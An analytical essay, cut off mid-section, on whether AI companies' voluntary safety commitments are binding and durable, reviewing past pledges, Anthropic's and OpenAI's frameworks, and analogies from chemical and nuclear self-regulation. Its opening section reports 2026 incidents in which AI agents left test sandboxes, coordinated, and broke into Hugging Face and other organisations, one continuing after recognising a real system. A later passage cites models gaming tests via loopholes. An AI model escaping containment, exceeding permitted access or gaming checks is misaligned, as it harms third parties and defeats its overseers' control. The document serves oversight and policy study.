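# Whether AI companies' safety commitments are binding and durable

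## What would make a safety commitment binding and durable

A safety commitment is an AI company's promise about how it will develop or release its models, including which dangers it will test for, which safeguards it will have ready, and when it will hold back. The companies at issue, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which laws often define by the amount of computation used in training (more than 10^26 operations, for example). Between them, these companies have published safety frameworks, signed pledges with governments and promised to admit outside evaluators, mostly without any law requiring it. A company can usually change a promise it wrote itself, so the promise's value depends less on its wording than on who can check it, what consequences a breach has, and who may cancel it.

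Some of these commitments concern people who misuse a model, and others concern misalignment, which means a model pursuing aims or taking actions that its developer did not intend. In the summer of 2026, a series of misalignment incidents had real victims.

### The incidents of 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. On 16 July 2026 it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its production infrastructure. (An agent is a model that carries out a task through many actions of its own.) The system gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. The company found no tampering with the public models and datasets on its site, reported the break-in to law enforcement, and did not yet know whose model was responsible.

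Five days later OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that the models were its own, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. OpenAI had been testing their hacking abilities in an isolated environment, with the usual safeguards deliberately turned off, and the models had left that environment and sought the solutions to the test. They had also got into four accounts on other services. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, later estimated that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack. Exame's *CEO da Hugging Face diz que risco existencial da IA* (2026) notes METR's caveats that the records did not capture all of the activity and that the investigators relied partly on other AI agents to read them.

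OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agent behaviour that led to the breach had emerged more than two months earlier, and OpenAI attributed it to a failure of alignment as much as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*.

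After OpenAI's admission, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations, in the worst case reaching a database with several hundred rows of production data. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic judged them closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because it had told the models that they had no internet access and they mostly took the real systems for part of the exercise. That classification is fair for much of what happened, though Anthropic also reported that one model recognised a system as real and carried on. By the end of September, Anthropic had counted four cases.

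Meta followed on 5 August, saying that one of its models had hacked another company during cybersecurity testing (Reuters, *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing*, 2026). Irregular, an outside testing firm, had accidentally given the model internet access, according to Fortune (2026). Google later confirmed a report, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May during a test that Irregular ran.

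The damage the companies have described was modest, but how the facts came out is more relevant to the value of a promise. Hugging Face caught its intruder, while the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach by 30 July had noticed nothing. The public learned of those cases because Anthropic looked for them and chose to publish.

### Statements, norms, commitments and hard structures

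A chief executive's remarks about safety may differ greatly in how far they commit the speaker. A statement of belief or intention leaves the speaker free to change course without breaking their word. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made such a statement in September 2026 when he told staff that the company could potentially pace its AI development, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for The Business Times' *Gambling with our lives* (2026).

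A norm is a shared expectation about how members of a group will behave, enforced only by approval and blame. OpenAI's top scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was wishing for a norm when he wrote that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become routine until the industry had common safety standards.

A voluntary commitment goes further, because the company has made a public promise that others can compare with its conduct. But no law requires the promise, and no outside body can enforce it as such. The White House Accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary commitment, since it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Only a hard structure gives someone outside the company's management the power to check whether the company is meeting a duty and to impose a consequence or order a stop.

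These four categories differ by degree, and international relations scholars have a better way to measure those differences. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) replaces the old question of whether treaties are "really" law with three measurable properties. Obligation means that a rule legally binds an actor, so its conduct is open to scrutiny under the procedures of a legal system. Precision means that the rule defines unambiguously what the actor must, may or must not do. Delegation means that third parties have authority to interpret and apply the rule, settle disputes about it and possibly make further rules.

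Each property comes in degrees and can vary independently. The 1963 treaty banning atmospheric nuclear tests is binding and quite precise but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, an East–West accord on security and cooperation in Europe, was moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. Abbott and colleagues reserve the word "hard" for arrangements in which all three properties, or at least obligation and delegation, are high.

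A commitment can be binding without being precise if a court can interpret it. The Sherman Act, the American antitrust statute, forbids "conspiracies in restraint of trade" and leaves courts to decide what that covers. Over time, their decisions make the vague words precise. Without such a court, the parties bound by a vague rule usually interpret it themselves, as a company does when it promises "adequate" safeguards and also decides what is adequate.

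Precision makes a breach of a rule recognisable, but it has no bearing on how strict the rule is. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally travel at 50 miles per hour and understand "slowly" to mean 10 miles per hour less. An instruction to drive slowly restrains these drivers more than a speed limit of 55 would.

Drafters can also soften an obligation that looks firm by using verbs such as "endeavour", making the duty depend on circumstances, or adding an escape clause. Most arms control agreements let a party withdraw if the party itself judges that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. The European Convention on Human Rights also contains exceptions, but they are narrowly drafted, and a court reviews whether the conditions for using them are met.

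Abbott and colleagues wrote about states, which have no sovereign above them. Companies are subject to governments. They can sign contracts that courts will enforce, and legislatures can bind them without their consent, so a soft arrangement between a company and the public is more often a choice than one between two governments is.

### Five tests

Five tests for any safety commitment follow from this account. An instrument can meet each of them to a greater or lesser degree.

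1. Is the duty precise enough that an outsider could recognise a breach? At the bottom of the scale that Abbott and colleagues use for precision are provisions so general that nobody can determine whether conduct complies. "We take safety seriously" sits there. A promise not to release a model that scores above a stated level on a named test until a specified safeguard works is near the top.

2. Does someone whom the company does not control check compliance? This is the mildest useful form of delegation. Independence has to be examined case by case, since a separate legal identity is not enough. Anthropic conducted its review of the 2026 incidents together with Irregular, the contractor in whose test environment they had occurred, and for that reason its talks with METR about a separate review, with access to all the transcripts, mattered more. The checker also needs to be present for as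 long as the duty lasts, which a contract of a few weeks does not secure.

3. Does a breach carry a consequence? Under a legal obligation, a party that causes injury owes reparation. A voluntary promise exposes the company to criticism and perhaps to the loss of customers. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a policy organisation, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Her list includes measurement standards, channels for reporting failed checks to people outside the company, and a requirement to fix what the testers find. Publicity alone still has some force. Abbott and colleagues observe that monitoring and published findings act as an implicit sanction on states that wish to appear trustworthy, and the same should hold for a company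 that sells to cautious customers.

4. Can anyone outside management stop training or release? A fine arrives after the event, and a large enough harm may leave nothing for a fine to repair. In July 2026 Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations on the day it found suspicious records, and OpenAI deactivated the research prototype. Both were decisions by the companies themselves. The test asks whether the same thing could have happened against their wishes.

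5. How difficult is the commitment to repeal? The three dimensions of legalisation do not measure this directly, although escape clauses come close. The things to look for are whose consent the company needs, how much notice it must give, and whether it alone judges that circumstances justify a withdrawal.

### Hard and durable are different properties

The first four tests concern how binding a commitment is while it is in force, and the last concerns how long it will stay in force. A commitment can be very strong in one respect and very weak in the other.

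A safety commitment can be binding without being durable. For example, a developer might sign an eight-week contract with a testing firm. The contract specifies the access the firm will get, sets damages if the developer withholds it, and lets the firm block a release until the tests are complete. A court would enforce every clause, but after eight weeks the developer would owe nothing and could decline to renew without breaking a promise.

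The two-term limit on American presidents lasted for a long time without being legally binding. George Washington left office in 1797 after two terms, and none of his successors won a third until Franklin Roosevelt in 1940. The custom had no enforcement mechanism, yet it outlasted many statutes of the period. It ended as soon as one popular president and his voters were willing to set it aside, and the country then wrote the limit into its constitution. Non-binding rules often become binding in this way. Abbott and colleagues note that non-binding declarations can shape practice and expectations over time and so help bring about binding agreements, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights did for the later covenant on civil and political rights.

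The two-term custom gives only limited reason to expect AI companies to keep their safety commitments. The custom had generations to take hold while conditions changed slowly, and a president could break it only in public. A company a few years old has had no such period to establish a safety promise, and it could break one without the public knowing.

### When a self-interested company keeps its promise

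Abbott and colleagues deliberately define legalisation by the features of rules and leave out whether anyone obeys them. Predicting obedience takes a further step. Assume a company that cares only about its own gains and losses. Keeping the promise costs it an amount C. Breaking the promise saves that cost but brings a loss L if others find out, which happens with probability p. The expected loss from breaking the promise is p multiplied by L, so the company keeps its word when

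C < p × L.

An example with invented numbers shows how detection and penalties affect whether a company keeps a commitment. A company has promised to delay a new model until it finishes a set of safety tests, and the delay would cost it $300 million in profit. If it skips the tests, there is a 20 per cent chance that someone finds out, in which case fines and lost customers would cost it $1 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, which is less than the cost of waiting, so the company skips the tests. If an on-site outside evaluator raised the chance of detection to 60 per cent, the expected loss would be $600 million and the company would wait. It would also wait if detection stayed at 20 per cent but the penalty doubled to $2 billion, because the expected loss would be $400 million.

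A race between rivals raises the left side. If a competitor is about to launch a comparable model, customers who leave during the delay may never return. If this adds $400 million to the cost of waiting, the total becomes $700 million. The promise then fails even with the evaluator in place, because it would hold only if detection were more than 70 per cent likely. The right side may also shrink, because customers can punish a careless supplier only by switching to a more careful one, and in a race there may be none.

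If the rivals accept the same delay, most of the extra $400 million disappears. This gives an economic reason for Altman's suggestion of slowing down with other laboratories and Pachocki's call for companies to coordinate. Altman also told his staff that some laboratories may not agree. Each laboratory that did agree would still gain by moving first while the others waited, so a joint promise has to pass the same five tests as a single company's.

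The simple condition ignores that a company can withdraw a promise instead of breaking it. Let W be the cost of withdrawing, perhaps $100 million in bad publicity and unhappy staff. In the version with the evaluator and no race, keeping the promise costs $300 million (C), breaking it costs an expected $600 million (p × L), and withdrawing it costs $100 million (W), so the company withdraws it. The promise holds only if C is smaller than both W and p × L, so strong checks and heavy penalties achieve little when withdrawing costs little.

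Real companies do not act on this calculation alone. Abbott and colleagues list reciprocity, reputation and normative considerations among the reasons why actors comply with rules, and a company's leaders may believe in what they promised. The calculation describes what happens when these motives weaken or when new leaders lack them. It also counts only the company's own losses, so OpenAI would leave out the hours that Hugging Face's staff spent rebuilding systems unless a customer, a court or a regulator made OpenAI bear a loss for them.

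A harder problem is that the condition assumes a company knows when it is breaching its commitment and chooses to do so. In 2026 OpenAI missed the signs of what its agents were doing, and Anthropic learned in July of intrusions that had begun in April. A penalty gives a company a reason to look for such events before others find them. But if only discovered breaches are penalised, the company also has a reason not to look, because others may not notice the breach. Anthropic's search found cases that the affected organisations it could reach had not detected. A commitment meant to cover misalignment therefore needs a precise duty to search and an outsider to check that the search took place.

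## How well companies have kept earlier voluntary pledges

AI companies have been making public safety pledges since 2023, and outsiders can now check whether some of those pledges were kept. This is hard because many of the pledges were vague and the companies hold most of the evidence.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft, agreed to eight commitments with the Biden White House. They promised to have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), to share information about risks with governments and each other, and to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits. They also promised to protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could use to run it. Eight more companies joined that September,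 and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same issues came into force, but nobody set up a way to monitor compliance.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 signatories. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the original text, and looked for evidence in what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 75.6 per cent of cases, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

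The average score was 53.3 per cent. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80 per cent) and Google (76.7 per cent), and Apple scored lowest with 13.3 per cent. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 44.6 per cent for the eight that joined in September. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. The average for that area is 17 per cent in the paper's abstract and 22.9 per cent in its results section, but the individual company scores fit the lower figure.

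Some of the high scores are weak evidence that companies kept their pledges. Watermarking, the labelling of AI-made images and sound, had the highest average score (92.2 per cent), partly because companies without models that generate images or sound passed automatically. Every company reported its models' capabilities, but companies also do this to advertise them. Meta's partnerships with child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

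The low marks also need to be read carefully, because a zero means that the researchers found no sufficient public evidence, and only one of the eight commitments was a promise to publish anything. A company might guard its weights very well but, for good security reasons, not disclose how. A company could also earn a point for a published policy that its staff ignored. The study therefore measures disclosure, which is related to conduct but not the same.

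The study by Wang and colleagues cannot show what the commitments changed, because it has no comparison group of companies that never signed. The researchers recommend that future signatories publish a report, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did to meet each commitment, partly to show whether the commitment changed what they did. They also recommend more precise wording. For instance, the signatories agreed to "empowering trust and safety teams" without saying what power such a team should have. By the researchers' criteria, only Google and Inflection had done this.

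### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a more specific promise to the British and South Korean governments. By the next summit, in France in February 2025, each company would publish a safety framework stating the levels of danger at which the company would act and the safeguards it would then have in place. According to AGORA's archived copy of *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable without adequate safeguards. If no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold, the companies committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all". They could change their approach later if they publicly explained why.

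This pledge is easier to check than the White House one, because anyone can see whether a company has published a framework. Four more companies had joined the original 16 signatories by early 2025. Soon after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed published frameworks from 11 of the 20, including ten of the original 16. The framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was still a draft. METR separately listed IBM's summary of its existing practices and Samsung's framework for AI that runs on its devices. Mistral, Inflection, Zhipu, NVIDIA, MiniMax, 01.AI and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had published no framework.

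The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog that campaigns against corner-cutting by technology companies, applied a stricter standard by asking whether each company had met every component of the pledge. It concluded that ten of the original 16 had not, including Meta and xAI, although both had published something. Six companies received an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B-. The letter grades are a critic's judgement, but they reflect a more serious complaint that even OpenAI and Microsoft had set vague thresholds. This complaint is more serious because the Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

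Progress after the deadline was slow. NVIDIA published a framework later in 2025. xAI had said in its draft that a final version would follow within three months, but it took about six. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted 12 of the 20 signatories with published frameworks in December 2025. Nine of the frameworks set capability thresholds, nine gave conditions for halting deployment and eight gave conditions for halting development. Ten months after the deadline, only six of the 20 signatories had a framework with all three, the main parts of what they had promised. These were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind (Google's AI laboratory), Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati company.

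The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no safety framework by the summer of 2026. The institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, sent both companies a questionnaire, which only Z.ai answered. The Seoul commitments contain no penalties for companies without a framework.

### OpenAI's compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", the problem of controlling AI systems much more capable than people. It said it would dedicate 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years. Because the pledge gave a percentage and a period, it looks like one that outsiders could check.

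Less than a year later, Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, reported that the team had never received what OpenAI had promised, according to people familiar with its work. Quartz, citing the same reporting, said OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for processors. One source said OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's actual share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to daily.dev's summary, *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

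The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research, according to a Bloomberg report that Goldman and Kahn (2024) cited. Most of the evidence about the missing compute comes from anonymous sources, but Leike wrote publicly when he left that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough compute.

OpenAI did not immediately respond to Quartz. That summer it told US senators who had asked about the pledge that it had always meant the 20 per cent for safety work across the company, not for a single team, and Altman repeated the pledge in that form. This is hard to reconcile with the original announcement, which introduced the team and the compute together. The pledge in this form is also almost impossible to check, because outsiders do not know how much compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a company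 can count much of its ordinary product testing as safety work. On the most generous reading, the four years run until July 2027, so OpenAI has not yet broken its pledge. Altman's September 2026 pledge to admit outside evaluators could become just as hard to check if OpenAI alone decides what counts as admitting them.

### System cards that came late

A system card, or model card, is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests and safeguards. The White House signatories promised public reports on their significant new models, and the Seoul signatories affirmed a similar practice. In the spring and summer of 2025, three companies released models to the public without a system card.

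Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. It said that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it had planned to publish a card when the model became generally available. In August, about 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaching the Seoul commitments, and Google replied that it was meeting them. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card and told TechCrunch that none would follow because the model was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July and published its card in August. Between those dates, Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, said the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities.

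OpenAI has the best of these defences, because the White House commitments covered only models more powerful than those already in use, and OpenAI had stronger models than GPT-4.1. Google's explanation is weaker, because calling the model "experimental" did not change the risk for people who could already use it. There is no good evidence in any of the three cases that the company skipped its tests, but outsiders lost the chance to examine the results before or when the public began using the model. A promise to publish is much less useful if the company can choose the date and which models count.

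Disclosure more generally seems to have declined. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, measures how much companies reveal about their main models. Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Part of the drop may come from changes to the index, since the researchers added new criteria and assessed companies such as xAI and DeepSeek for the first time. But IBM scored 95 under the same criteria, which shows that a high score was possible.

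### What the AI Safety Index measures

The Summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers far more than any single pledge, assessing nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains, such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and governance. The Future of Life Institute collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts then gave the companies letter grades in the domains they knew, weighting the indicators as they saw fit, and the institute averaged the grades on a scale from 0 to 4.3.

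Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01. Meta received a D+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The letter grades are less reliable than the ranking, because the institute lists OpenAI's overall grade as a C in its table and as a C+ in its text.

The reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to dangerous limits. Anthropic drew the sharpest criticism for removing its pledge. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was weakening before governments had built a durable replacement.

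The grades call for some caution. The institute concedes that it cannot verify what companies say and has to assume that their official reports are truthful. It also has difficulty telling a company with poor practices from one that says little about good ones. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) pointed out that the scores do not certify how safely a given model performs in use. The evidence stops in early June, so the grades do not reflect the break-ins that companies disclosed in July and August.

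The institute is not neutral either. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement, organised by the institute, that calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another records whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. Both reward agreement or cooperation with the institute more than safety. But these are only two of the 37 indicators, and the finding about pause pledges does not depend on them, since anyone can check it by comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework.

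Tests of the models themselves give a different order from the index. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reported that Gray Swan, an AI safety start-up, has launched a tracker that measures how models behave as agents. One test measures how often a model exploits a loophole to score well without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8 per cent of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8 per cent. Yet Google's Gemini 4 models were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material they processed. Neither result could have been predicted from Google DeepMind's third place in the index. Buyers can learn more about how a model behaves from tests of that model, while the index is more useful for comparing what companies promise and disclose.

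### Lessons from chemicals and nuclear power

Unlike these studies, research on the chemical industry compares companies that made a pledge with similar companies that did not. After a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the American chemical manufacturers' association created a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice on matters such as pollution prevention and plant safety, but in the programme's early years the association did not require outside verification and had no serious penalty for members who fell behind.

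King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, followed about 3,600 American chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996, using the toxic-release figures that plants must report to the government. They compared each facility's emissions with those of similar-sized facilities in the same line of business. Companies that joined Responsible Care tended to be dirtier than those that did not. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and by some estimates they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that without explicit sanctions, such a programme attracts companies that want a good reputation without the effort.

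Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme. But in a companion study of the same years, they estimated that membership cut the likelihood of accidents by more than two-thirds. A plausible explanation is that an accident destroys a company's own equipment and brings in inspectors, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If that is right, a voluntary programme can help companies do what already serves their interests, but it achieves much less when the harm falls on outsiders. An AI company likewise has stronger reasons to prevent an embarrassing break-in than to use scarce compute to reduce dangers that the whole world would share.

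In 1979, after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, American nuclear utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Its teams, which include staff on loan from other utilities, inspect and grade each plant about every two years. INPO presents the grades at a private meeting of the industry's chief executives, so the head of a badly run utility has to face the others. The utilities' mutual insurer requires INPO membership and considers the grades when it sets premiums. The federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission also keeps its own inspectors at the plants and can order a reactor to shut down.

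Joseph Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) describes how these parts worked together. Its title refers to the utilities' belief that an accident at one plant would endanger the whole industry. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but this peer pressure had little effect until the Commission shut the plant down in 1987, after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board for changes, and the top executives left.

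The contrast suggests that self-regulation works better when independent inspectors check compliance and someone else can impose a serious penalty. But the evidence that INPO succeeded is weaker than the evidence that Responsible Care failed to reduce pollution. Nuclear plants became more reliable, but it is unclear how much INPO contributed, because every nuclear utility belonged to it, leaving no non-members for comparison, and the Commission was tightening its own rules in the same years.

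The nuclear model also had advantages that AI companies lack. Most utilities at the time were regional monopolies, so they could spend an extra month on repairs without losing customers to a rival, and they could usually recover approved safety spending through their rates. INPO's inspectors also knew fairly well what a safely run reactor looked like, whereas researchers still disagree about how to tell whether an advanced AI model is safe.

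AI's closest equivalent to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) is the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its members have signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. In February 2026 the Forum announced that they had shared such information, but the Future of Life Institute noted that it gave no details of which firms had shared what. INPO also keeps its plant reports confidential, so that staff will speak frankly. But it inspects and grades its members, and it is backed by an insurer that can raise a utility's premiums and a regulator that can close a plant, whereas the Forum has no such insurer or regulator behind it.

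## Company safety frameworks and how they are changed

AI companies set their own safety standards in their safety frameworks, whereas nuclear operators in the United States follow standards that others write and enforce. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed within months with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three have since revised their frameworks, Anthropic eight times.

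### From capability test to amendment

The frameworks share a basic procedure. The company tests what a new model can do, decides whether it has reached a threshold and, if so, adds stronger safeguards. Someone signs off on further training or release, and the company publishes its reasoning. The company can also amend the framework, which can change any of these steps.

Companies mostly choose their own tests. Anthropic's first policy set some tests and a schedule in advance, and the company had trouble following the policy. In its log of changes to the policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late and that some tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. The next version, in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six. It also replaced the prescribed tests with a requirement to argue that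 a model was far enough from each threshold.

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and one with Critical capability could open unprecedented new ones. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets four. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic training and the other for well-funded teams developing new weapons. The third covers AI systems in sensitive positions that could carry out sabotage, and the fourth covers the automation of research. A model crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

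xAI's framework of August 2025 is more exact, because it sets scores on named tests. One of its criteria is that a model should lie in fewer than half of the cases on a test of honesty under pressure. That is a precise rule and a lenient one, like the 55-mile speed limit for drivers who would otherwise have slowed to 40.

The required safeguards depend on which threshold a model reaches. Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the High threshold must have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold must also have them during development. The AI Lab Watch blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* judged this version better organised than its predecessor. But it objected that the sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that a safeguard worked, so the framework "isn't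 much of a commitment".

Anthropic promises to maintain at least its current protections against weapons misuse, called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3). These protections include software that blocks dangerous requests and answers, limits on who can get exemptions, and rewards for people who report ways around the defences. For sabotage and automated research, its own plans are mainly monitoring, security research, testing and reporting.

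At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind sends its response plans to internal bodies such as its AGI Safety Council, according to a passage quoted in *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition*. Directors have a role at Anthropic and OpenAI, but none of these procedures requires a regulator or an independent evaluator to consent.

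Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, explaining the dangers of its models and why it believes the benefits justify them. It may redact the public version but must disclose that it has done so, and at least 200 employees receive the full text. Anthropic must get an outside review if the report covers a model past the research threshold and the redactions prevent readers from judging the report's conclusions, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of Anthropic's directors, asks for one. About once a year, Anthropic hires a third party to check whether it followed its main procedures, though not whether the results were safe.

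The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. Anthropic must publish the new text no later than the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no advance notice. Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. Some changes tightened the policy, such as the one in April that let the Trust demand outside reviews and approve the reviewers. Others loosened it. In July, the minimum of 200 readers replaced a rule that entitled all staff with regular clearance to the unredacted Risk Reports.

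Some laws now require companies to publish and follow a safety framework, but the companies use documents separate from their voluntary frameworks to comply. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework in May to cover its legal duties and left the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. Anthropic has a similar compliance document. This seems to let a company rewrite its more ambitious promises without changing the document it shows to regulators.

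### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models that could cause a catastrophe unless safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If a model was about to reach a threshold and the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would have to stop.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped that promise. The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the current text, Anthropic says of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". They now include protecting model weights against theft by state-backed hackers, which Anthropic had previously promised for its higher safety levels. Anthropic also began publishing a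 Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it grades itself on but does not regard as hard commitments. In April it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks fit.

Anthropic (2026) said it made the change partly because the risk from its models is hard to measure. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue convincingly that the risk is low. But passing those tests does not prove that the risk is high, and laboratory trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a model reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but ambiguous results were weak evidence that they should. It also argued that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone, citing the research organisation RAND, which judged that the highest level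 of security is not currently possible.

The policy also argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen.

Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, describe another problem with the old promise. If crossing a threshold forces a company to pause or to pay for very costly safeguards, the company has a reason to conclude that its model has not crossed it. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed such a threshold. Once a model could fully do the work of an entry-level researcher, the old policy required a written case that misalignment risks were under control. Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below this threshold,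 but conceded that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised.

Version 3.0 then removed the entry-level threshold, and with it the duty to produce the written case. It kept only a much higher threshold, whose definition Anthropic revised in April and again in July.

People disagree about how much Anthropic gave up. The first version of the policy already had an exception for an "extreme emergency" in which a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. In October 2024 Anthropic widened this exception, in a footnote, to cover any competitor about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Williams and Freund therefore think the promise to pause was conditional from the start, and they had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. A commenter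 in the online discussion *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* disagrees, arguing that the old text clearly read as unconditional and that the change was massive. The commenter is right about the impression the policy gave, because a reader of the 2025 summary would have had no reason to expect the exception. Williams and Freund also fault Anthropic for letting people believe the promise was firmer than it was.

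Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but later viewed it more positively. Anthropic could have kept the promise and fallen behind, kept it and used the exception, or dropped it openly, and they consider dropping it openly the most honest option. They also welcome the Risk Reports, particularly because they cover models that only Anthropic's staff can use. They mainly regret that Anthropic gave up a way to show the world that it considered the danger serious. A pause would have done this, whereas a report in which the company admits a high risk and then justifies a release will attract much less attention. They also fear that other companies will copy the weaker promise without the reports.

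Their comparison omits a fourth option. Anthropic could have kept the promise but let someone outside management decide when the exception applied. That would have addressed the worry about falling behind without leaving the decision to the people under the most commercial pressure.

Anthropic lost some trust by withdrawing the promise, but no obvious money. It has since raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Investors were presumably paying for its growth rather than the new policy, but the sum suggests that W, the loss from withdrawing a promise, was small compared with what Anthropic would have lost in a long pause.

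### Clauses about rivals

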